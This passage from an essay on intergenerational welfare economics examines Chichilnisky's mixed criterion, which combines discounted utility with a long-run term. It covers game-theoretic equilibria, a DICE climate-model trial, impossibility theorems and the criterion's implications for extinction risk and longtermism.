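The forest example shows how a falling rate helps. If weights proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on replace the constant rate, neighbouring generations in the far future have almost equal weights, so ten hard generations no longer outweigh an endless series of better ones. Rebuilding raises the discounted part if it starts after 36 generations or more, and raises it most if it starts after 76. The long-run gain is the same for every starting date, so adding it doesn't change the best date.

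Beltratti and colleagues prove more generally that when the discount rate falls to zero, the path that maximises the discounted part also maximises the mixed criterion. This repair seems to give up a lot, because the planner has a best path but would have chosen the same one using the discounted sum alone, which is a dictatorship of the present.

Chichilnisky presents the need for falling rates as a strength, because surveys suggest that people discount this way. She cites rates of about 15% a year for projects up to five years away, 10% at ten years, 5% at thirty to fifty and 2% at a hundred, and calls the evidence tentative. Even if the figures are right, they are no more evidence for the mixed criterion than for a discounted sum with falling rates and no long-run term. Falling rates also don't remove time inconsistency. If each generation restarts the series of weights from itself, it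 will again choose to begin rebuilding 76 generations later.

Figuieres and Tidball, in *Sustainable exploitation of a natural resource*, keep the constant rate and instead restrict the planner to blends of two programmes, the discounted optimum and the golden rule. The planner sets the blend by choosing a single share between 0 and 1, and can't follow the first programme now and switch to the second later. This makes a maximum possible again. However, society could still follow the excluded paths, and some of them score higher, so the restriction needs a justification beyond the two axioms.

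### Generations as players

No generation controls the whole path, so Asheim and Ekeland treat the generations as players in a game, each trying to maximise the mixed criterion. They look for stationary Markov equilibria, in which every generation follows the same rule and consumption depends only on the current stock. The rule is an equilibrium if no generation can gain by briefly departing from it while its successors keep to it.

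The outcome depends on the stock the society inherits. Suppose the discount rate is 4% a year and θ is 0.5. A society with few machines or a badly depleted forest may earn more than 4% on an extra unit of stock. In every equilibrium, it then builds up the stock until the return falls to 4%, as a discounting planner would, and the long-run weight has no effect. A society with a larger stock, on which the return is already below 4%, may conserve more than a discounting planner would.

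The extra conservation works through a threshold. Suppose every generation follows the rule of keeping the forest at a certain size, but cutting it down to the discounting planner's level if it ever falls below that size. If one generation cuts a few trees too many, the forest falls below the threshold and later generations cut it down to that level. The first generation would gain little and lose a large part of the long-run term, so it doesn't cut the extra trees. Thresholds can't encourage rebuilding in the same way. People can fell many trees quickly but can't grow them quickly, so a brief period of restraint won't bring a forest to a size where later generations would keep it larger.

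Many thresholds can support an equilibrium. Ekeland and colleagues found a whole continuum of long-run stocks that a society could settle at, each of which it can approach from one side only. In one equilibrium there is no threshold at all, and the society simply follows the discounted path. To choose among them, Asheim and Ekeland assume that each generation coordinates on an equilibrium that is almost the best available and expects later generations to do likewise. As "almost" becomes stricter, one pattern remains. The society keeps whatever stock it inherits if the return on an extra unit lies between θ times the discount rate and the discount rate itself, here between 2% and 4%. It runs a larger stock down until the return rises to 2%. With θ close to zero, it keeps nearly any stock that a discounting planner would run down. (The limiting pattern is not quite an equilibrium by their definition,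 which allows only finitely many thresholds.)

They find the outcome attractive because each generation protects successors who would otherwise be worse off, but has no unlimited duty to save for those who will be better off. Less attractively, two societies with the same preferences and the same kind of forest can keep forests of different sizes forever because one inherited more trees, and neither will restore a depleted forest beyond the point where a discounting planner would stop. The forest that gave everyone 0.5 would therefore stay as it was.

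This pattern of behaviour may not require the game. Asheim and Ekeland note that sustainable discounted utilitarianism, which discounts later generations only if they are better off, produces much the same conservation. It has a best path in the Ramsey model and is time-consistent, but it violates strong Pareto.

### A trial in a climate model

*Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship* (Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky, 2017) applies the criterion to the 2008 version of DICE, which William Nordhaus built by joining a Ramsey growth model to a simple climate model. Economists use DICE to find the emission cuts that maximise a chosen measure of welfare. A computer can't take a limit over endless time, so the paper replaces the long-run term with undiscounted utility at a final date, given as 2200. In the table, emission control is the share of emissions that policy prevents,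 and output is in trillions of dollars.

| Criterion | Emission control, 2015 | Emission control, 2105 | Warming, 2195 | Output, 2195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discounting (1.5% a year) | 0.16 | 0.44 | 3.47°C | 781 |
| No discounting | 0.25 | 0.67 | 2.36°C | 815 |
| Mixed, θ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.05 | 1 | 2.31°C | 318 |
| Green golden rule (θ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.94°C | 322 |

A weight of 1/60 on the final date, chosen to match the weight on each of the model's sixty periods, gives the same policy as standard discounting. Policy barely changes until θ falls to about one billionth. When θ is one ten-billionth, the planner cuts emissions less than a standard discounter in 2015 but prevents all emissions by 2105. The delay resembles the postponed rebuilding of the forest, although here the final date limits how long the planner can wait.

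Generations in the middle do badly under this plan. Output in 2155 is 266 trillion dollars, compared with 494 trillion under standard discounting. The discounted sum gives most weight to early generations and the final term gives weight to the last, so those in between get little from either. Botzen and colleagues give this as a reason one might prefer not to discount at all.

Their values of θ are not comparable with those in the forest examples, because they don't scale the discount weights to sum to 1. Lowering the discount rate therefore makes the discounted part larger relative to the final term. At θ = 10⁻¹¹, cutting the rate from 1.5% to 0.1% raises peak warming from 1.04°C to 2.00°C, whereas a lower rate usually reduces it. This reversal is due more to the scaling than to either axiom.

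The trial can't test the axioms because it has only finitely many generations. Every ranking then depends on finitely many generations, so a ban on dictatorships of the present can't be used to distinguish one way of ranking from another. Putting extra weight on the last date is just another way of weighting those generations.

The output figures are also hard to reconcile with the stated set-up. The green golden rule is supposed to maximise utility at the final date, yet output in 2195 is less than half of what standard discounting produces. Climate damage can't account for this, since in the standard version of the model 3.47°C of warming reduces output by only about 3%. If the final date is 2200, standard discounting would leave people at that date much better off, so the reported run can't maximise their utility. Perhaps the final date is later than the paper states, as sixty ten-year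 periods would run to about 2600. Or the software may have missed the true maximum, although Botzen and colleagues report that it found one in every run.

These doubts affect all the results for extreme weights. The finding for a weight of 1/60 is easier to believe because, at a discount rate of 1.5% a year, the extra term raises the weight of utility in 2195 only from about 6% to about 8% of the weight of utility in the first decade.

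## Whether the axioms secure fairness, and what they mean for longtermism

A ranking can avoid both dictatorships and still treat generations very unequally. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted part of the mixed criterion gives generation 1 a weight of 0.1 and generation 2 a weight of 0.09. Suppose one of these two generations will have a utility of 1 and the other 0.5, and all later generations fare the same either way. The mixed criterion ranks the outcome higher if generation 1 has the higher utility, only because generation 1 comes first. It therefore violates finite anonymity, under which swapping two generations' utilities makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

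Later generations can fare much worse. Suppose everyone lives at 0.5, and a policy would raise generation 1 to 0.53 while pushing generations 50 to 1,000,000 down to 0. The gain adds 0.003 to the discounted part, and the losses subtract just under 0.0029. The long-run term doesn't change, because the policy affects only finitely many generations. So the mixed criterion favours the policy for every θ. Asheim objects in *Sustainable Intergenerational Preferences* that one axiom protects the present and the other the infinite future, but neither protects generations in the finite future. The middle generations in the DICE trial were in this position.

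### What equal treatment costs

Chichilnisky's defenders can reply that no ranking can meet every desirable condition. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) recounts Peter Diamond's 1965 proof that a complete ranking with both strong Pareto and finite anonymity cannot be continuous in the sup norm. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued score can represent a ranking with both properties.

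Basu and Mitra's proof shows that there aren't enough real numbers to score every stream as the axioms require. Each generation gets a different fraction between 0 and 1, with every fraction used. For every real number r between 0 and 1, stream r gives 1 to the generations whose fractions are below r and 0 to the rest. By strong Pareto, raising one generation in stream r from 0 to 1 produces a stream with a higher score, so there is a gap between the two scores.

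For any larger number s, stream s has all the 1s of stream r and infinitely many more. If the extra 1 in the improved stream r is where stream s has a 0, we can swap two generations to move it to where stream s has a 1. Under finite anonymity, the swap leaves the score unchanged. The improved stream r then has 1s only where stream s does, and it lacks some of stream s's 1s, so it scores lower than stream s. The gap for r therefore lies entirely below the gap for s. Each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of r and only countably many fractions.

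Diamond's result follows because, in a continuous ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, every stream ties with exactly one constant stream, whose level could serve as a real-valued score.

One option is to give up continuity and scores. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but later work showed that the proof requires some form of the axiom of choice. Greinecker and Nielsen modify Svensson's construction so that two streams with randomly drawn utilities almost never tie, though nobody can write down the resulting ranking.

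The impossibility results show that Chichilnisky couldn't have added finite anonymity to her other conditions. But she could have kept equal treatment by weakening strong Pareto instead. Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim did this in 2012 with rank-discounted utilitarianism, which gives the largest weight to the worst-off generation, the next largest to the second worst-off, and so on, regardless of when those generations live. Its score is real-valued and continuous, and it satisfies finite anonymity and avoids both kinds of dictatorship. However, some gains don't raise the score. For example, a stream that gives 1 to generation 1 and 0.5 to every other generation ties with a stream that gives 0.5 to every generation.

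### Counting the present only when the future is better off

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2012), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, also weaken strong Pareto, but start from a different idea of fairness. Under their condition, Hammond Equity for the Future, a sacrifice by the present generation that benefits all later generations equally cannot make the stream worse if the present generation is still better off than the later ones afterwards.

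The mixed criterion violates this condition. With a discount factor of 0.9 and θ = 0.5, if the present generation's utility falls from 0.9 to 0.6 so that every later generation's can rise from 0.4 to 0.41, the score drops from 0.425 to about 0.420. A small enough θ would make the score rise instead, but for any θ above 0, the score still drops if the gain to later generations is small enough.

Asheim and colleagues describe a class of rankings that meet the condition. One type is sustainable discounted utilitarianism, which works backwards. Let V be the score of the stream that begins with generation 2, and δ the discount factor. Then

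> W(u) = (1 − δ)u₁ + δV if u₁ is below V, and W(u) = V otherwise.

The present affects the score only if the future is better off. If V is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, a first generation at 0.3 lowers the score to 0.48, but one at 0.8 leaves it at 0.5, the same as if that generation had lived at 0.5.

Every ranking in the class satisfies both of Chichilnisky's axioms. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism also protects the generations that the mixed criterion neglects. Under the policy that pushes generations 50 to 1,000,000 down to 0, the score starts at 0.5 and, working backwards, is multiplied by 0.9 for each of those generations, which leaves it close to 0. The earlier generations are then better off than the future, so they can't raise the score.

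These rankings give up a condition that the economist Tjalling Koopmans used in 1960 to derive discounting. It requires that trade-offs between the first two generations don't depend on how well off later generations are. Asheim and colleagues single it out as ethically questionable, and I agree, because a sacrifice by generation 1 may look quite different if everyone after generation 2 will be poor.

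### What stationarity rules out

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism also satisfies stationarity, which means that if two streams have the same first generation, removing it and moving everyone else forward doesn't change their ranking. The mixed criterion lacks this property, and Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) show why it must in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*. They prove that on converging streams, any ranking that has a continuous score and satisfies strong Pareto and stationarity is a dictatorship of the present.

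The theorem doesn't assume discounting. We can score each stream by the level of the constant stream it ties with. If we start with 1 forever and repeatedly put a generation at 0.5 in front, the score falls each time. By stationarity, each new score depends only on the added 0.5 and the previous score. If the scores levelled off at some s above 0.5, by continuity adding a generation at 0.5 to a stream worth s would leave its score unchanged. But by strong Pareto, 0.5 followed by s forever is worse than s forever, so the scores must converge to 0.5.

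In the same way, if a stream has a run of generations at 0.6 followed by 0 forever, its score approaches 0.6 as the run gets longer. Once the run is long enough, the stream ranks above one with an equally long run at 0.5 followed by 1 forever. For a discounted sum with factor 0.9, this takes 23 generations. The full proof extends the argument to all converging streams. It is an open question whether streams that don't converge could be an exception.

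The forest example shows how the mixed criterion avoids the theorem. With θ = 0.5, rebuilding at once lowers the score by 0.05 compared with never rebuilding. If seven identical generations come before both plans, the discounted loss shrinks but the long-run gain does not, so rebuilding raises the score by about 0.002. Stationarity rules out this reversal, and the same reversal leads each generation to postpone the work.

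A ranking can be stationary and avoid the dictatorship of the present if it is not continuous. One example from Asheim and colleagues ranks every stream with an infinite total above every stream with a finite total. It compares streams with infinite totals by their discounted sums, and streams with finite totals by their plain totals. This ranking has a real-valued score, satisfies strong Pareto and is neither kind of dictatorship, so it meets Chichilnisky's definition of a sustainable preference. Yet with a discount factor of 0.9, it ranks a stream with twenty generations at 1 and all later generations at 0.01 above a stream with every generation at 0.6. Her axioms rule out such results only when combined with other conditions.

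Asheim and colleagues also note that strong Pareto already rules out a dictatorship of the future. If two streams differ only in that generation 1 is better off in one, strong Pareto ranks that stream higher, and we can reverse the ranking by changing the beginnings of the streams. So for anyone who accepts strong Pareto, only the axiom against a dictatorship of the present adds anything.

### A test with extinction risk

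In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt define longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of our time, or, in its strong form, the key priority. Longtermist authors rarely discuss Chichilnisky, and the connection to her work is mostly implied. Her criterion might seem to support longtermism because it is designed to stop the present from determining everything.

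The following illustrative test is not taken from Chichilnisky's papers or those of her critics. Suppose each generation has a utility of 0.6 until extinction, every period after extinction counts as 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table gives expected values for four patterns of extinction risk.

| Risk of extinction after each generation | Undiscounted total | Discounted part | Long-run term |
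|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 120 | 0.574 | 0 |
| 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on | Infinite | 0.154 | 0 |
| 1%, then half as much each time | Infinite | 0.590 | 0.588 |

Halving a constant extinction risk of 1% doubles the expected total, but people still die out eventually with probability 1, so the long-run term stays at 0. The discounted part rises by only 0.024. Raising generation 1 from 0.6 to 0.84 would count for slightly more than halving the risk, for every θ, because both changes affect only the discounted part.

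A discounted sum with a factor of 0.9999 and no long-run term gives a very different answer. If we don't scale its weights to sum to 1, halving the risk raises it from about 59 to about 118. This ranking is a dictatorship of the present, but it is much closer to longtermism than the mixed criterion with a factor of 0.9. The result in this example depends on how quickly the discount weights shrink, which neither axiom restricts.

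The long-run term matters only if humanity has some chance of surviving forever. In the last row, the risks shrink fast enough to leave a 98% chance. The risk also falls in the third row, but generation t exists with probability 1/t, so extinction is certain even though the expected number of generations is infinite. The mixed criterion ranks this prospect below a constant risk of 1%, while the undiscounted total ranks it above.

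Wilkinson argues in *How to neglect the long term* that rejecting longtermism has theoretical drawbacks if the rejection applies even to people who have promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people. With a discount factor of 0.9 and certain extinction, the mixed criterion neglects those future people, and one of the drawbacks is that it violates finite anonymity.

### Discounting only for extinction

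Chichilnisky's 1996 axioms allow a planner to give later generations less weight just because they come later. By 2020 she had moved closer to equal treatment, and she and her colleagues rejected such discounting as discrimination by date of birth. They point out that at a discount rate of 2% a year, a life starting 35 years from now would count for about half as much as an identical life starting today. In their main theorem, a generation's weight is the probability that it will exist.

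They justify these weights by repairing the lottery in which an impartial judge might turn out to be anyone. Each person has the same chance of being selected, given that their generation exists. With a 1% risk of extinction per generation, generation 100 has a weight of 0.37 relative to generation 1, compared with 0.00003 under a discount factor of 0.9. The lottery exists only if the expected number of people is finite, so it fails if every generation is the same size and the extinction risks for successive generations are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

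The main theorem assumes that policy can't change extinction risk. An extension lets policy affect who exists, gives non-existence a utility of 0, and adds up expected utility. If half of the 1% risk is natural and half is human-made, removing the human-made half raises the expected total from 60 to 120, so this criterion gives much more weight to preventing extinction than the mixed criterion did.

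Kenneth Arrow worried that without discounting, early generations would have to save far too much. Extinction risk limits the problem. Suppose generation 1 can give up some utility to raise every later generation's utility by 0.001. If the extinction risk is 1% per generation, the expected number of later generations is 99 and their total expected gain is 0.099, so a larger sacrifice isn't worthwhile. But if the risk is one in 100,000, the gain is almost 100, which would justify any sacrifice on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that cheaper clean technology is reducing the sacrifices that climate policy requires. That helps with climate change but doesn't answer Arrow's worry about saving in general.

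Their extinction-discounted sum is still a dictatorship of the present by the 1996 definition. They respond by bringing back the mixed criterion and suggest a new reading of its weights, in which θ is the probability that humanity dies out at some point and 1 − θ is the probability that it never does. This would make θ a matter of fact instead of an ethical judgement. But their main model assumes that dangers such as asteroids and the warming sun make extinction certain eventually, so θ is 1 and the long-run term disappears. If θ is below 1, the new reading has an odd consequence. Only the long-run term counts if humanity survives forever, so the welfare of any particular generation matters only in histories where humanity dies out.

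### Averages and infinite totals

Nakamura keeps finite anonymity and continuity by weakening strong Pareto. Two further conditions then lead to ranking streams by their long-run average utility, for streams that have one. Under the first, adding the same amount to one generation's utility in both streams doesn't change their ranking. Together with finite anonymity, this makes it irrelevant which generation receives a given amount of utility, so the planner can spread the total for the first T generations evenly among them. Under the second, the planner can compare two streams by replacing the utility of every generation after T with the average of the first T generations. If one stream ranks at least as high as the other after this replacement for every sufficiently large T, it must also rank at least as high without the replacement.

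The resulting criterion treats any two generations equally but, like any long-run average, is a dictatorship of the future. It does badly in the extinction test because the long-run average is 0 whether the risk is 1% or 0.5%, so halving the risk has no value. Raising generation 1's welfare has no value either.

In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord keeps both strong Pareto and finite anonymity by using undiscounted hyperreal totals, as Pivato does. A stream of 1s has an infinite total, ω, and taking 1 away from any one generation reduces the total to ω − 1. Basu and Mitra's theorem doesn't apply because these totals aren't real numbers. Ord cites Pivato, not Chichilnisky, when he says the method avoids both dictatorships. In the extinction test, the method agrees with the undiscounted totals of 60 and 120, apart from infinitesimal differences, and ranks both infinite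 cases higher.

As with Pivato's ranking, completeness depends on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter. If we accept only the verdicts that hold for every ultrafilter, we get exactly the overtaking criterion, which Chichilnisky rejected as incomplete.

Ord also acknowledges that his approach is "fanatical", meaning that any fixed chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. The mixed criterion avoids this because its scores are bounded. Suppose θ = 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and a world faces a constant 1% risk of extinction. Giving that world a one-in-a-million chance of surviving forever at a utility of 0.6 then counts for less than raising generation 1's utility by 0.00001. Ord suspects that the remedy for fanaticism lies in limits on what we can be morally required to do. On this view, giving up a large benefit to ourselves so that all later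 generations gain a little might be better but not required.
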